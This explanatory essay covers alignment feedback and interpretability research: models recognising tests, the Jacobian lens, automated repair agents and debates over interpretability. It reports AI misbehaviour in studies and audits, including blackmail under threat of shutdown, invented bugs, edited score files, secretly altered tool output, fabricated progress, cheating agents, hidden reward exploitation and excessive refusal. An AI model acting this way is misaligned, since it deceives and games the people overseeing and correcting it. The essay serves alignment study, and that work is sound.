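Developers can correct only the errors they can see. Someone who grades a model's answers will notice rudeness but may miss a subtle mistake about a drug, and training then rewards the mistake. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Two reviewers who each overlook 10% of errors will both miss 1% if their oversights are independent, but 10% if they overlook the same ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this problem could arise when AI agents do safety research, because agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Training also concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers could then combine many results that look sound into an overconfident judgement that a model is safe.

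Corrections also have to come before a problem spreads or does irreversible harm. Suppose 100 people exploit a loophole in its first week, and the number grows by half each week. By the time the developer closes it, 150 people a week are using it if the fix takes one week, and about 2,600 if it takes eight. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face began working together within hours, so a weekly review of the logs would probably have been too slow.

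Finally, the tests have to resemble the way people use the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Further safety training made it behave well in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved on coding tasks with many steps. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have stopped correcting the model too early.

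### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic set of tasks can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and measured no misalignment. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing just two prompts, and using sparse autoencoders instead worked no better.

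Running the same tests more often would not have revealed this, just as checking a thermometer more often would not help if it showed 20 degrees whenever someone looked at it. Looking inside the model helped because the usual measurement had failed.

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied the same model with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It translates activations into words the model is inclined to write. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final activations, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a matrix, J. The lens reads a set of activations h as

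lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)).

Here W is the model's table of output weights, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1. These activations tend to make the model write the tokens with the largest shares, now or later.

The lens averages effects across texts, so opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose that raising one activation by 1 raises the score for "fake" by 3 in half of all texts and by 1 in the other half. It also raises the score for "Paris" by 4 in half of the texts and lowers it by 4 in the rest. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens connects the activation with "fake" and not with "Paris", although the activation affects "Paris" more in every text. Unlike a probe, the lens is built from how activations affect what the model writes. That may help to explain why its directions also changed behaviour when researchers removed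 them.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens suggesting the situation was not real, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs, or 7%.

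Finding no blackmail in 180 independent runs would normally give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1.7%, but this assumes the runs are a fair sample of what the model would do in a real office. The 7% is not a forecast for real offices either. Removing 28 directions at many layers could affect the model's reasoning in other ways, and the DeepMind team says a core difficulty is showing that such a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

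### From audits to training

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to cases from the audit that Anthropic did of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in 2026.

| What the model did | Some words the lens listed |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a program and decided to invent one | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
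| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without mentioning it | "hiding", "secret" |
| Got a second agent to approve an action and treated the approval as a person's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

A careful reader of the full transcripts could have seen all four actions. The lens added evidence about whether they were accidents. A model might leave out that it had replaced a number because the detail seemed unimportant, but the word "secret" in the lens output suggests that the omission was deliberate.

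The system card for the earlier Opus 4.5 describes a test in which an auditing agent gave the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. While the model was reading the results, the lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had treated them as a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions or false material into its input. The model's answer was still false and looked like a refusal to pass on bad news about its maker, but a developer would need to correct a different fault.

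In these audits, interpretability changed what people believed about a model. Gurnee and colleagues also used it to change one. If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, they reasoned, then training it to say different things when asked to reflect should change its reasoning when nobody asks. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
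2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection about the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on the rest of the task.

The model then behaved better on tasks that nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens's readings of those tasks, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. In this case, a theory about the model's internals led to a new way to train it and correctly predicted the result. The theory was about a broad class of representations, and nobody had to trace a complete circuit.

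The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it might miss misbehaviour a model has practised enough. The concepts it detects may also have no effect on the answer, as with many of the probes in earlier experiments. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it normally rejected, "BUT" ranked high in the readings, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

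It also helps to know what to look for, as with GPT-4o's persona features. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in how a reward system scored its answers, and to hide that aim from users. At the start of this model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", the lens often listed "reward" and "bias" among many ordinary words. It never listed them for a normal model.

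### Repair by trial and measurement

Feedback can be very effective when errors are easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the whole job of correcting ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion weights.

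An agent read about earlier methods, proposed one of its own, and wrote a program to carry it out. Once a monitor approved the program, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. All five agents could see one another's results before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

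On each benchmark, a method is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the original model's result and a perfect result. A method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

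The agents improved the model on all ten failures. Their best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a goal but not its purpose) and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. The top method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Most of this came from trial and measurement. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning and 28% on training the model to prefer one answer to another. In its summary of the study, Anthropic credits "iterative testing" for the result on deception. But 24% of the methods also steered or edited activations. For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction that controls refusal, which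 interpretability researchers had found in 2024. The agents used some earlier findings about mechanisms, but they didn't have to work out why a model deceived before reducing its deception.

A comparison with people also shows how much the repeated measurements mattered. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

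The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If every method had a true score of 50 and each measurement had a typical error of 3, the highest of 150 scores would be about 58. The unseen benchmark is therefore better evidence than the winning scores. Some agents tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting an unchanged method. The researchers caught some kind of cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and they reported none of the methods from those attempts.

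The study also showed how incomplete measurements can give misleading results. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Their highest-scoring version closed 48% of the gap, but it also refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The agents would have delivered this version if a check for excessive refusal hadn't rejected it. The best version that passed every check closed only 22% of the gap.

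In a last test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, they closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The version that Anthropic released after its full training closed 72%. However, the agents had optimised for this audit, which covered only ten failures.

Other groups have built similar loops. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that their agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. People still have to choose what to measure. After its own earlier experiment, Anthropic concluded that designing evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, and reported that its agents had cheated in ways it did not anticipate. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that a single run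 can produce a couple of hundred sets of changes full of jargon, and that researchers who read them often get the wrong impression.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that the approach covers failures nobody has a test for. They also did not check whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took only half an hour. A failure that appears only after days of work would take far longer to measure, and a rare one might not show up in the tests.

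### What interpretability should aim at

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand to deal with these gaps. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei called for something like a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He compared the process to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. On this view, inspection is part of the feedback loop and gives developers a better way to measure errors.

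Amodei's best argument is that developers cannot reliably detect deception by asking a model about it or observing its behaviour. He compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The experience with Sonnet 4.5 supports him, but the scan he wants is a long way off. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, while Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems by 2027.

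Later in 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It was disappointed with progress, including its own work on sparse autoencoders, and pointed to obstacles such as self-repair. The team now picks a practical problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges its work by a measurable task, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Using a measurable task guards against self-deception. The team had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be to be useful. It still considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott call the whole quest misguided.

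In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends, as his personal view, the field's original aim of understanding models completely. He compares a repair that nobody understands to fixing a program by changing settings until it runs. Such a repair may stop working at any time, and the next generation of models will differ from this one. Someone who knows why a repair works is more likely to know when it will fail. As evidence of progress, Gao cites OpenAI's sparse models, whose circuits are far simpler than the circuit researchers found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences about Mary and John. He admits that complete understanding might be impossible.

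One reader objected that even a complete answer to one question about a model requires an argument that nothing else in the model invalidates it, and that nobody can hold that much detail in mind. Another defended Gao, arguing that training against an internal sign of bad behaviour might remove only the sign. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

Measurable tasks have drawbacks too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that they favour methods that outscore simpler ones, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now". In the comments on the team's post, one critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. A defender replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

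In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one correct set of parts to find. Just as a biologist may study a cell or a whole animal depending on the question, the best description of a model for controlling its answers may differ from the best one for detecting deception. If so, a full and true account of the circuits could still be unsuitable for a particular task.

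By late 2026 the DeepMind approach had the clearest results on commercial models, and the best example was the correction to Sonnet 4.5's test results. The Jacobian lens had brought Amodei's scan somewhat closer, but Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. Gao's programme had its most rigorous successes in small models, and he named an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a possible next step. Barez and colleagues include both the pragmatic and the ambitious approach among six current research directions. They still list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary for safety as an open problem.
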